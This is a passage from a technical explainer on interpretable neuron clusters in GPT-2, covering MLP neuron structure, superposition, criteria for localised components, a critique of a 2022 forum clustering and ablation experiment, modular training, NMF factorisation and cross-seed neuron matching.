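# Interpretable neuron clusters in GPT-2 and what they show about localised model components

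## Neurons, clusters and localised components in GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, it produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model learned its internal workings from data, so nobody specified what its parts do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by inspecting the numbers inside a network while it runs and changing them to see what happens. In one small line of work, they sort GPT-2's neurons into clusters and test whether a cluster has a recognisable job, such as handling medical text, the letter B or years. A cluster that does is a candidate for a localised component, meaning an identifiable part of the model that carries out a function, so that removing it harms that function much more than others.

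### One token through one block

When GPT-2 Small processes the text "The treaty was signed in", it looks up a vector of 768 numbers for the last token, "in", and adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the start of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

The vector then passes through 12 blocks with the same structure, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. Each block starts with layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The attention heads then take weighted sums of information from this position and earlier ones (here, perhaps, the fact that somebody signed a treaty), and the block adds the result to the residual stream. After a second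 normalisation, the MLP layer processes each position separately, and the block adds its output to the stream as well. At the end of the model, a final normalisation and an unembedding matrix turn the vector into logits, one score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary (after "signed in", years should score high), and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The neurons sit inside the MLP layer. With x for the normalised vector going in, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the layer as

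`MLP(x) = W_out · GELU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out`

In GPT-2 Small, W_in turns 768 numbers into 3,072, and W_out turns 3,072 back into 768. In between, GELU acts on each of the 3,072 numbers by itself. Its formula is GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Large positive inputs go through almost unchanged, large negative ones come out near zero, and mildly negative ones leave a small negative remainder. Each of the 3,072 hidden units is a neuron. Multiplying out gives

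`MLP(x) = b_out + Σ_j a_j · w_out,j`  with  `a_j = GELU(w_in,j · x + b_in,j)`

so every neuron has two sides. The input side is row j of W_in together with a bias, and it settles when the neuron fires, that is, for which x the activation a_j is large. On the output side is column j of W_out, the neuron's output vector. It is a fixed direction that the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by the activation.

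Suppose a neuron in the last layer has an output vector whose inner product with the unembedding row for "1970" is 0.5. At an activation of 2, the neuron raises the logit for "1970" by 1, ignoring the rescaling in the final normalisation. For a neuron in an early layer, the same product measures only part of its effect on the logit, because all the later layers also take its output as input.

Neurons can be clustered by whether they fire on the same text, add similar vectors to the residual stream, or matter for the same predictions. These measures of similarity don't necessarily produce the same groups.

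### Four models called GPT-2

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained four sizes.

| Model | Layers | Width of residual stream | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Large | 36 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 184,320 |
| XL | 48 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 307,200 |

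In every GPT-2 model, the MLP layer is four times as wide as the residual stream. The name "GPT-2" is ambiguous, which matters when comparing results. Radford and colleagues use it only for the largest model, while many later papers use it for Small. Small is listed with either 117 million parameters, the figure in the original paper, or 124 million, the figure OpenAI gave after correcting an error.

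All four models are weak by current standards, but researchers still use them for practical reasons. The weights are public, and the smaller models run on modest hardware. Researchers have also retrained Small and Medium from several random seeds, so one can check whether a finding is an accident of one training run. GPT-2's MLP layers are simple, whereas many newer models multiply each activation by a second, gating term before the output matrix, which makes it harder to describe a neuron by one firing condition and one output vector. New results also add to those on an already well-studied model. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (October 2026) still ablates sets of neurons in GPT-2, and other work uses GPT-2 Small as the small model in comparisons with newer ones.

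### Why a group might be the right unit

A neuron is only one direction in activation space, and the GELU is the reason to single it out. Without the GELU, one could rotate the 3,072 hidden numbers in any way, undo the rotation inside W_out, and have a model that computes the same thing with entirely different neurons. With the GELU, this fails. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 3 and −3. The GELU returns about 3 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives 4.24 and 0, which the GELU leaves almost unchanged, so rotating back gives about 3 and −3 instead. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity acting on its coordinates one by one, so there is no comparable reason to single out its individual coordinates.

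A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron means, but there is usually no simple answer. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated things. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in vision models that fire for unrelated subjects such as poetry and dice. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which changing the neuron's activation must also affect the model's behaviour for both unrelated concepts.

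In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then scored how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activations. The vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 reached 0.8, and by the forum post's count only 5,203, under 2%, captured more than half of the variance. A low score doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because the neuron may have one complicated function or GPT-4 may have explained it poorly, and OpenAI found that humans wrote better explanations. Still, the results are discouraging for anyone hoping to understand the model one neuron at a time.

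The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". In a space of d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore give each feature its own nearly perpendicular direction, at the risk of some interference, in which one active feature makes others appear slightly active. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they are rarely active together, and the benefit of representing more of them outweighs the interference.

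Elhage and colleagues showed this in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a model to compress a list of features x into a narrower layer and reconstruct it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With two dimensions and five features that were usually present, the model stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles, but it never did so without the ReLU.

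This demonstration is clean, but it uses toy models, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They also cite a result in which polysemantic neurons appear even though the features do not outnumber the neurons.

If a feature is a direction across several neurons, it is natural to look for the neurons that contribute heavily to that direction. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, searched for such sets in the MLP activations of GPT-2 Small and two newer models. They found that the features for different weekdays share a core set of neurons, while other neurons distinguish one day from another. Redundancy is another reason to study groups. Gurnee and colleagues repeatedly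 found near-duplicate neurons that fire on the same word, and families of neurons that act on the same set of tokens.

The weekday result also shows a weakness of simple clustering. Most clustering algorithms put each neuron in exactly one group, but a core neuron that serves several weekdays belongs in more than one, as does a neuron that fires for both poetry and dice. If superposition spreads a feature over hundreds of neurons, no small group will capture it. Sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite activations as combinations of many learned directions, are the better-known response to this problem. Clustering assumes that enough of the model's structure lines up with groups of whole neurons for this simpler method to find some of it.

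### Five claims that a cluster can support

Suppose a researcher clusters the neurons in the late layers of GPT-2 Medium and labels ten of them "years". The example is realistic, since Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in that model whose output vectors raise the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, and others that lower them. She might mean any of five things by that label.

1. The group exists. Its ten neurons resemble each other more than chance would produce. This takes a baseline, because an algorithm told to return 100 groups will return 100 groups from pure noise. One can cluster randomly rotated activations and see whether equally tight groups appear. (Gurnee and colleagues used this kind of rotation when they matched neurons across random seeds, and found that 1 to 5% of neurons are universal, with a close match in the other models.) The group should also come back when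 one clusters again on different text.

2. Its label fits. On text that played no part in choosing the label, "years" predicts when the neurons fire, or which tokens their output vectors favour. These are separate predictions. Some of the neurons that lower the logits of years fire far more often when the next token really is a year; Gurnee and colleagues think they fire when a year is plausible but not certain. The label "years" fits such a neuron perfectly well, and a reader who concluded that the neuron promotes years would have the sign wrong. OpenAI warns about the same gap in its own explanations, which describe a correlation with the input text and are silent on what the neuron does downstream.

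3. The group affects the behaviour. Ablate the ten neurons, which means replacing their activations with zero or with their averages, and the model gets worse at predicting years after text like "The treaty was signed in". The choice of replacement matters. Zero may be far from a neuron's usual value, and then some of the damage comes from the unnatural value and has nothing to do with years.

4. It affects this behaviour more than others. Say that the ablation raises the model's loss (its prediction error) on years by 0.3, to use an invented number. If the loss on months, surnames and commas also rises by 0.3, the group is important but has no special tie to years. If the loss elsewhere rises by 0.02, and ablating ten random neurons from the same layers costs about 0.02 on everything, then the effect is selective. The random neurons should be about as active as the chosen ones, or the comparison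 is too easy to win. A localised component needs this claim.

5. Nothing else in the model carries the function. This is much harder to show, and for years it is probably false. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that many year neurons, each with partly independent errors, combine into one estimate of whether a year comes next, so ten of them could be a fraction of the total. Attention heads could supply a year from earlier in the text. Networks also show a hydra effect, in which later layers make up for a part that somebody has removed. A small effect from ablation therefore doesn't prove that the ten neurons were idle, and a large one doesn't prove that they worked alone. Barez and colleagues make the general point that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway and miss all the others.

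The claims in this list do not imply one another, so each needs its own experiment. Ten neurons that look nothing alike could matter a great deal to how GPT-2 handles years, and removing a tight cluster with an accurate label could change nothing. For this reason, Shafran and colleagues tested separately whether a feature detects its concept and whether amplifying it steers the model's text.

### What kind of literature this is

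There is little work on neuron clusters in GPT-2, and its reliability varies. Some of it consists of progress reports on forums, including a 2022 attempt to cluster the neurons of GPT-2 XL. These reports often describe openly what failed, but their experiments tend to be quick, and no peer reviewer has checked them for problems such as missing baselines. Single-author preprints can be very detailed, but they rest on one person's code and judgement. For example, *Darkness Visible* (April 2026) assigns roles to 27 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 and classes the remaining 3,040 or so as entangled. Its finding may well be right, but until somebody else reproduces it, it deserves less weight than the main results of Gurnee and colleagues, which have held up across several training runs with public code.

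## A first clustering of GPT-2 XL neurons and its failed test

In 2022 Nathan Helm-Burger, a data scientist with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to move into AI alignment research, tried to sort the neurons of GPT-2 XL by topic. He posted his progress on the forum LessWrong. *Progress Report 1*, from March, is mostly about small transformers he trained on Wikipedia, but it lists "clustering then encapsulation" as something to try on a pre-trained model. Over the next few months he looked for neurons that mattered for particular facts, grouped them, and attached tokens to the groups. He then damaged one group to test whether the model would get worse at that group's topic, and found that it got worse at the other topics by just as much.

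The attempt is useful mainly because it covers the whole task in a few short posts. Anyone who repeats the work will face the same choices, and several of his choices could each have caused the negative result on their own.

### Tracing a fact to single neurons

Helm-Burger started from causal tracing, a method for finding which activations inside a model matter for a given fact. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues had developed it and released a notebook with the code. The method needs three runs for a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Paris".

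1. Run the prompt normally and store the activations.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower" and run the prompt again. The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, so the probability of "Paris" drops.
3. Keep the noise, but put one stored activation back at one layer and one token position, and see how far the probability recovers.

That activation's importance is the probability of the correct answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. For example, if the noise cuts the probability of "Paris" from 0.60 to 0.05, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.20, the activation scores 0.15 (these numbers are invented). Meng and colleagues used this method and found that the most important activations were those of the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name. They then tested the finding by editing the weights of such a layer to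 change a fact. The forum post *But is it really in Rome?* examines those edits and warns that the intervention is more finicky than it looks and that readers could infer too much from it.

The original method restores a whole vector at a time. In *Progress Report 2*, Helm-Burger increased the "resolution" to single neurons and began running the modified method on the roughly 1,200 facts that came with the notebook. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so there are about 369 million pairs of neuron and fact at each token position. He mentions that the run was slow but doesn't explain how he made it feasible or whether he restored each neuron separately.

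After looking at a couple of hundred plots, he saw two patterns, which sometimes appeared together. In a "vertical group", a narrow band of important neurons ran through many layers. In a "horizontal group", many neurons within one layer were important. He saw less structure in other text. When he traced a Harry Potter passage that repeats the name "Dursley", the important neurons were so scattered that he averaged them layer by layer instead.

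The vertical pattern is odd if the points in the plots really were neurons. The order of neurons within an MLP layer is arbitrary, because shuffling the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out together gives exactly the same model. Neuron 2,000 in layer 10 therefore has no special relation to neuron 2,000 in layer 11. Coordinates of the residual stream do correspond across layers, because every layer adds to the same 1,600 numbers. If the same positions appeared in layer after layer, a likely explanation is that the code was restoring coordinates of the MLP layer's output, the vector the original notebook works with. This is a guess from a one-line description of some plots, but Helm-Burger wrote that he wasn't confident in the code, which nobody else had reviewed. The same ambiguity arises in his final test.

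### From importance scores to communities

The tracing gave him a list of links between neurons and tokens, each with an importance score. This is a bipartite graph, meaning a graph with two kinds of node in which links only run from one kind to the other. To cluster the neurons he needed links between neurons, and he got them from a function in the Python library NetworkX. According to the documentation of NetworkX's *collaboration_weighted_projected_graph*, the link between neurons u and v gets the weight

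`w_uv = Σ_k 1 / (d_k − 1)`

where the sum runs over every token k that links to both neurons, and d_k is the number of neurons that link to token k. The formula comes from Mark Newman's work on scientific collaboration, with papers in the place of tokens and scientists in the place of neurons. Two people who wrote a paper alone together probably know each other better than two out of a hundred co-authors. In the same way, a token that only two neurons share ties them together strongly, while a token that links to half the layer hardly counts.

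The importance scores don't appear in this formula. The NetworkX source code confirms that the function uses only which tokens two neurons share and how many neurons each of those tokens has, so a link with an importance of 0.0001 counts as much as one with 0.3. Causal tracing gives nearly every neuron at least a tiny score. If Helm-Burger had kept a link for every nonzero score, every token would link to every neuron, and with T tokens and N neurons each pair of neurons would get the same weight, T/(N − 1), leaving no clusters to find. He must have used a cut-off to get a useful graph, but he doesn't give it, even though the clusters depend on it. The library has a more general function that accepts a custom weight, so keeping the scores would have taken only a few extra lines of code.

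He then ran the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups (it calls them communities) with high modularity. Modularity compares the weight inside the groups with the weight one would expect there if the links fell at random, given how strongly connected each neuron is:

`Q = (1/2m) Σ_ij [w_ij − s_i s_j / (2m)] δ(c_i, c_j)`

Here s_i is the total weight of neuron i's links, m is the total weight of all links in the graph, and δ(c_i, c_j) is 1 if the two neurons are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Adding up group by group gives a form that is easier to use by hand:

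`Q = Σ_c [ W_c/m − (S_c/2m)² ]`

with W_c for the weight of the links inside group c and S_c for the sum of s_i over its neurons. Putting everything in one group always gives Q = 0.

In a small example with six neurons and three tokens, token 1 is linked to neurons A, B and C, token 2 to D, E and F, and token 3 to C and D. Tokens 1 and 2 have three neurons each, so each pair they connect gets a link of weight 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5. Token 3 has two neurons, so the link between C and D gets a weight of 1/(2 − 1) = 1. With six links of weight 0.5 and one of weight 1, the total weight m is 4. Each neuron's total link weight s_i is 2 for C and D and 1 for the others.

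| Split | Weight inside each group | S_c of each group | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC / DEF | 1.5, 1.5 | 4, 4 | 2 × (0.375 − 0.25) = 0.25 |
| AB / CD / EF | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 2, 4, 2 | 0.0625 + 0 + 0.0625 = 0.125 |

Modularity is higher for the split that keeps tokens 1 and 2 together, even though C–D is the strongest link. The example also shows how the lost importance scores can affect the graph. Suppose token 3's links to C and D were barely above zero. A cut-off that removes them leaves two separate triangles and raises Q for ABC/DEF from 0.25 to 0.5. With a lower cut-off that keeps them, C–D remains the strongest link.

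Louvain checks only some of the possible splits. It starts with each neuron in its own group and goes through the neurons one by one, moving each to the neighbouring group that raises Q the most. When no move helps, it treats each group as a single node and repeats. This is fast and doesn't require choosing the number of groups in advance, but the result can depend on the order in which neurons are visited. In the example, if Louvain visits C first, C joins D because that is the better move at that moment. A and B then pair up, as do E and F. After that no single move or merger raises Q, so the algorithm stops at AB/CD/EF with half the best score. Anyone who uses Louvain on neurons should therefore run it many times and keep only the groups that recur.

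Helm-Burger assigned tokens to each community by adding up the strengths of the links from its neurons to each token. He did use the importance scores at this step. But the same links had produced the community, so even a meaningless community would get some top tokens. Testing whether a label fits requires new text. In *Progress Report 5* he planned something closer to such a test. He would repeat the importance measurements on text with known topics and tag each cluster with the topics it related to most.

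### The work that inspired it

Helm-Burger wanted to cluster a transformer's neurons, as Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper and colleagues had done for smaller networks in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). Filan and Casper's team represented each network as a graph built from its weights alone, with neurons as nodes and large weights between neurons in adjacent layers as strong links.

They used spectral clustering, which their earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), explains. The algorithm takes the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that encodes which nodes are connected, and computes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each node gets one number from each eigenvector, so it becomes a point in k-dimensional space, and strongly connected nodes tend to be close together. An ordinary clustering method, k-means, then groups the points.

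The score for the result is the n-cut, or normalised cut. In the form that *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives, it is

`n-cut = ½ Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)`

where W(X_i, rest) is the weight of the links that leave group i, and vol(X_i) is the total link weight of its nodes, the same quantity as S_c above. Low is good. In the six-neuron example, ABC/DEF cuts only the link C–D, which gives ½(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.25. AB/CD/EF gives ½(1/2 + 2/4 + 1/2) = 0.75, so the two measures agree about which split is better.

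Helm-Burger considered switching to this method for comparison, and wondered whether to try various numbers of clusters and keep the one with the lowest n-cut. That search would always favour the fewest clusters allowed, because merging two groups can never raise the n-cut. Filan and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the number of clusters at 12 and repeating some of their experiments with 2, 4, 7 and 10.

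More importantly, they compared each trained network with a baseline of 50 random networks, made by shuffling the trained network's weights within each layer. Shuffling changes how the weights are arranged but not their values. They clustered the shuffled networks too and checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut. The trained networks were often more clusterable than the shuffled ones, which is evidence for the first of the five claims, that the groups exist.

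Helm-Burger reports no comparison with a random baseline, and his method badly needed one. The projection connects all neurons linked to the same token, so even random links between neurons and tokens produce a graph with communities. A suitable baseline would randomly rewire these links, keeping the number per neuron and per token the same, and then repeat the rest of the procedure.

### Damaging the "athlete" cluster

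In the final test, later in 2022, Helm-Burger partially damaged a cluster by different amounts and measured the model's loss and accuracy on words that belong to a topic. He took keywords from Wikipedia articles on that topic and used the one to three sentences of text leading up to each keyword as the prompt. He expected the model to get steadily worse as he increased the damage, with the largest decline on the cluster's own topic.

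He tried three kinds of damage. One was random noise multiplied by an intensity. Another was the same noise shifted downwards so that it could only lower the values. The last was to multiply the values by a number between 0 and 1. (He describes the noise as Gaussian with values between −1 and 1, which can't be quite right, because Gaussian noise has no such limits.)

| Test | Target | Topics compared | Samples per topic | Where he applied the damage |
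|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toxic comments | Toxic comments, harmless comments, athletes | 150 | Just after the MLP layer |
| 2 | Athletes | Athletes, artists, companies | 800 | Not stated separately |
| 3 | Toxic comments | As in test 1 | 150 | Just before the MLP layer |

Each target made up about 2 to 3% of the neurons in every layer. The model was presumably still GPT-2 XL, in which case that is about 6,000 to 9,000 neurons in total.

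Performance fell smoothly as the damage increased, as he had expected. But performance on the targeted topic was no worse than on the others, so Helm-Burger considered his second hypothesis disproven. He thought a developer could use the first result to let outside evaluators test a dangerous model in a weakened state, reducing the impairment step by step.

### Why the damage may have been general

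"Disproven" is too strong, because the experiment had several problems that would hide a real topic cluster if there was one.

The most serious problem is where he applied the damage. He writes that he changed the activations "just after the MLP layer", before the model adds the result to the residual stream, and that in the third test he changed the hidden states just before the layer. Taken literally, neither of these is the set of neurons. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each MLP layer, but the vectors that enter and leave the layer have only 1,600 coordinates. Each output coordinate is a sum over all 6,400 neurons, so adding noise to 2% of these coordinates disturbs a small part of what every neuron contributes, whatever its topic. Adding noise to an input coordinate also affects all 6,400 neurons, since each one takes that coordinate as input. Either kind of noise would be expected to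 produce what he found, a general decline that isn't specific to any topic. He may have damaged the neurons themselves and described it loosely, in which case this explanation fails. However, the description of the vertical bands makes the literal reading somewhat more plausible, because it suggests that his "neurons" may have been output coordinates from the beginning.

It is also unclear where the "athlete" cluster came from. The Louvain clustering in his April post worked within single layers, but the clusters in the test include a few percent of the neurons in every layer. He may have combined many small communities, or picked the neurons that scored highest on athlete prompts without any clustering. The second method would probably select neurons that matter for almost any prediction. A neuron that helps the model finish a sentence about a footballer may help just as much with a sentence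 about a bank. Finding neurons specific to athletes would require comparing each neuron's importance on athlete prompts with its importance on other prompts, which he doesn't mention doing.

He also had no random control. If damaging a random 2 to 3% of each layer had done as much harm, the clustering would have found nothing. If it had done much less, the cluster would contain important neurons with the wrong label, which would be a more interesting failure. Without this control, the smooth curves show only that damaging a few percent of every layer hurts the model, as anyone would expect.

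The choice of topics made the test unnecessarily hard. Wikipedia articles on athletes and artists are both biographies, full of birthplaces, nationalities and dates, so a "biography" cluster would harm both equally. Toxic and harmless internet comments also share most of their language. Similar topics can't fully explain the failure, because companies and athletes differ a good deal, and the second test had 800 samples of each. But a small preference for athletes could have gone unnoticed, and he gives no figures for the smallest difference the test could have detected.

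Finally, he selected the neurons by causal tracing, which restores something in a damaged run, but tested them with nearly the opposite intervention, damaging something in a healthy run. The two methods can disagree completely when neurons duplicate each other. Suppose that either of two neurons is enough for the model to produce "Paris". Each looks essential in causal tracing, because restoring it brings the answer back, but useless in the final test, because removing it alone changes nothing.

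Helm-Burger ended his last post on the clusters by recommending a method that deals with this problem, although he was mainly attracted by its speed and cleaner code. Neuron Shapley values give each neuron its average contribution over all the possible contexts of other neurons. If V(S) is the model's performance when only the neurons in set S are working, and n is the number of neurons, the value of neuron i is

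`φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]`

where S runs over all sets that don't contain i. In the example with two duplicates, each neuron contributes everything if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets half the credit. With thousands of neurons there are far too many sets to try, and the method relies on sampling. The existing code was for image networks. He planned to adapt it to the MLP layers of transformers and retest on the same data, but by then the time he had set aside under his grant was over.

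Helm-Burger's test bears directly on only one of the five claims about a cluster, selectivity, and if his description of where he put the noise is taken literally, the test is uninformative even about that. He never tested whether his groups were real or whether their labels fitted. The negative result is a weak reason to doubt that GPT-2 XL has groups of neurons for topics, but a better reason to distrust a cluster presented with a plausible list of tokens and no intervention.

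### Training a model to have clusters

If ordinary models don't split neatly into groups, one can try to train them so that they do. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, took this route, and GPT-2 Small was one of their models. They adapted Filan's spectral method to a single weight matrix W, dividing its inputs and outputs into k clusters each, and defined clusterability as the share of the squared weights that stays within matching clusters:

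`C = Σ (W_ij² with i and j in the same cluster) / Σ (all W_ij²)`

A random division into k equal clusters scores about 1/k. In an image classifier with ordinary training, the best two-cluster division they found scored 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. They report similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, and call such clusters "highly enmeshed".

This result is weaker evidence against clusters in GPT-2 than it would be in an image classifier. In a transformer, one side of each MLP matrix consists of residual stream coordinates, which are not a privileged basis, so (layer normalisation aside) rotating them would change C without changing what the model computes. Groups of neurons could also fire together or promote the same tokens even if the weights score low.

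Golechha and colleagues make a model more modular by adding clusterability to the training objective. Training minimises the usual prediction loss minus λ times the clusterability C, with λ = 40 in the reported results. They cut each layer into equal blocks of consecutive neurons and let training move the weights into the blocks, because starting from spectral clusters gave no lasting advantage. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on a subset of Wikipedia and found that, except in the first layer, the input matrices of the MLP layers could become more modular than the output matrices without a loss of performance.

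They then switched off all clusters but one, for each of four clusters in turn, and checked whether the model still got right the predictions that it had got right before. In a version of GPT-2 Small that they fine-tuned on the same data without the extra term, no single cluster was enough for about 30% of the samples. In the modular version this was true of only about 1%. (Golechha and colleagues describe these samples as relying on all four clusters, but their counting method only shows that no cluster worked alone, and two together might have been enough.)

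For the image classifier, they also found clusters with recognisable roles. One was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, since accuracy on deer collapsed without it and held up when it was the only cluster running. Helm-Burger wanted a similar result for athletes. For GPT-2 Small, they counted how many clusters a prediction depends on but didn't show that any cluster handles a particular topic or kind of word. The model also had these clusters because the training objective rewarded them, so they are weak evidence of how the original GPT-2's neurons are organised.

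## Grouping neurons by when they fire

Golechha and colleagues got clusters by training for them. To look for clusters in an ordinary GPT-2, one can run the model on some text, record every neuron's activation at every token, and group the neurons that fire on the same tokens. The groups depend on the text, how one measures similarity between neurons' activations, and how many groups one asks for. Any of these choices can hide real groups or produce groups that aren't there.

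### Factoring the activations of one text

Alammar (2021), in *Ecco*, presented an open-source library for looking inside language models such as GPT-2. One of its tools is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the table of activations A by the product of two much smaller tables:

`A ≈ W H`, with no negative numbers in W or H

For n neurons, T tokens and k factors, W is an n × k table and H is a k × T table. Each row of H is a pattern of firing across the text, and the matching column of W shows how strongly each neuron follows that pattern. The usual form of the algorithm adjusts both tables to minimise the squared difference between A and WH.

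Take four neurons and a text of three tokens, with factor 1 active on "he" and "her" and factor 2 active on "saw":

| Neuron | "he" | "saw" | "her" | Weight on factor 1 | Weight on factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Neuron D takes part in both factors. The Louvain algorithm that Helm-Burger used would have to put it in one group or the other, so NMF suits polysemantic neurons better. However, listing a factor's members requires choosing a cut-off for the weights. NMF also requires non-negative input, and GELU activations can fall to about −0.17, so one has to set the negative values to zero or shift them first.

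Alammar applied NMF to the first layer's activations on a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. He asked for ten factors, which is also the default listed on the Ecco library's *NMF* documentation page. One factor was active on the pronouns. Others were active mainly at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, and he took this as a sign that some neurons are sensitive to position. An interactive figure in his earlier blog post, *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models*, shows four groups of neurons, each associated with generating a certain type of token.

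The pronoun factor may not come from GPT-2 Small, because Alammar doesn't name the model behind that figure. He names DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2 Small, for another example. A diagram of the method in the same paper also has 18,432 neurons, which fits DistilGPT-2's six layers of 3,072.

A factor from one short passage is weak evidence that its neurons form a group. If the passage has 200 tokens, each neuron is described by only 200 activation values, and two neurons that fire on the same dozen pronouns could do different things in a cookery blog or a Python file. A factor that is active at the beginning may also come either from neurons that respond to early positions or from neurons that respond to what the narrator is talking about there, and separating the two would require many texts. Alammar himself recommends using such pictures as a starting point for testable hypotheses.

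A better version of the experiment would use thousands of passages and keep only the factors that recur across repeated runs, as with Louvain.

### One neuron, several topics

NMF lets a neuron belong to several groups. *Disentangling Transformer Language Models as Superposed Topic Models* (Lim and Lauw, 2023) goes further and splits single neurons into topics. The method uses only weights, so it groups the words a neuron promotes, not the text on which it fires. The paper is included here because Lim and Lauw added a check on activations afterwards.

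They switched on one neuron in isolation, computed its effect on the logits, and kept the few hundred words at the top. Then they built a graph of these words, with links weighted by normalised pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words occur together on Wikipedia than chance would predict:

`NPMI(a, b) = log[ P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] / ( −log P(a,b) )`

The score is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that only ever appear together. If each of two words appears in 1% of text windows and both appear in 0.1%, the score is log 10 / log 1,000, or 0.33. A heuristic splits the graph into smaller sets of words, and an exact solver then forms a topic from the ten words in each set with the highest total score.

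A few hundred words will contain some coherent sets of ten by chance, so Lim and Lauw ran the same procedure on 50,000 random pools of tokens as a control. A random pool gave 5.8 topics on average, and its best topic scored 0.145. For GPT-2 Small's MLP neurons, counting only their direct effect on the logits, the figures were 9.8 topics and 0.218. The neurons therefore show more structure than chance, but most of a long list of topics for one neuron should be expected from noise.

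In the paper's example, neuron 245 in layer 11 yields six topics. One is about markets ("wholesale", "price", "demand") and scores 0.197, and another is about colours and shapes and scores 0.187. The other four, including one about sport, score between 0.069 and 0.106. That is above the average random topic (0.064) but below the best topic in a typical random pool, so I would trust only the first two labels.

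To check activations, Lim and Lauw ran GPT-2 on standard collections of documents, counted how often each neuron was among those a token activated most, and took topics from the neurons with the highest counts. On a collection of newsgroup posts, the 20 topics from GPT-2 Small scored 0.164 or higher for coherence within that collection, compared with 0.085 for the best conventional topic model. However, an algorithm selected those 20 topics partly for their coherence on the same collection. Some of the conventional models used the same selection step, but probably with far fewer candidates. Lim and Lauw also use "neuron" for coordinates of the residual stream as well as for MLP neurons, and the topics in this check came from the coordinates. The check therefore doesn't show that an MLP neuron with a "markets" topic fires on text about markets.

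### Matching neurons across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues used a much larger corpus and a different test of whether a firing pattern is real. If a neuron responds to something the model needed to learn, a model trained from another random seed may have a neuron that fires on the same tokens. They compared five GPT-2 Medium models (a to e), which differ only in their seed, on 100 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, papers, code and other text.

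For neuron i in model a and neuron j in another model, they computed the Pearson correlation of the two activations a_i and a_j:

`ρ(i, j) = E[ (a_i − μ_i)(a_j − μ_j) ] / (σ_i σ_j)`

where μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation over the corpus. They then kept the best match for neuron i in each of the other four models. With 98,304 candidates per model, the best match will look decent even for a neuron with no real counterpart, so the number needs a baseline. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a random Gaussian matrix, which is approximately a rotation, and searched for the best match among the resulting mixtures of neurons. The excess correlation of neuron i is the average difference:

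`excess_i = ¼ Σ_m [ max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ_rot(i, j) ]`

where m runs over models b to e. To use invented numbers, a neuron whose best matches average 0.76, with an average of 0.20 in the rotated layers, has an excess of 0.56. They call a neuron universal if the excess is above 0.5, and admit that no principle dictates this threshold.

The rotation is a good baseline because it keeps all the information in a layer and destroys only the privileged basis. If the models had learned the same features but stored them in arbitrary directions, real neurons would match no better than the mixtures.

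Anyone who wants to repeat this should not store the activations. Gurnee and colleagues put the storage for two models at 36 petabytes. That looks like a slip, since 98,304 neurons times 100 million tokens at four bytes each is about 39 terabytes per model, but it is still too much for most people. Their solution is to rewrite the correlation as

`ρ = (Σxy − n x̄ ȳ) / ( √(Σx² − n x̄²) · √(Σy² − n ȳ²) )`

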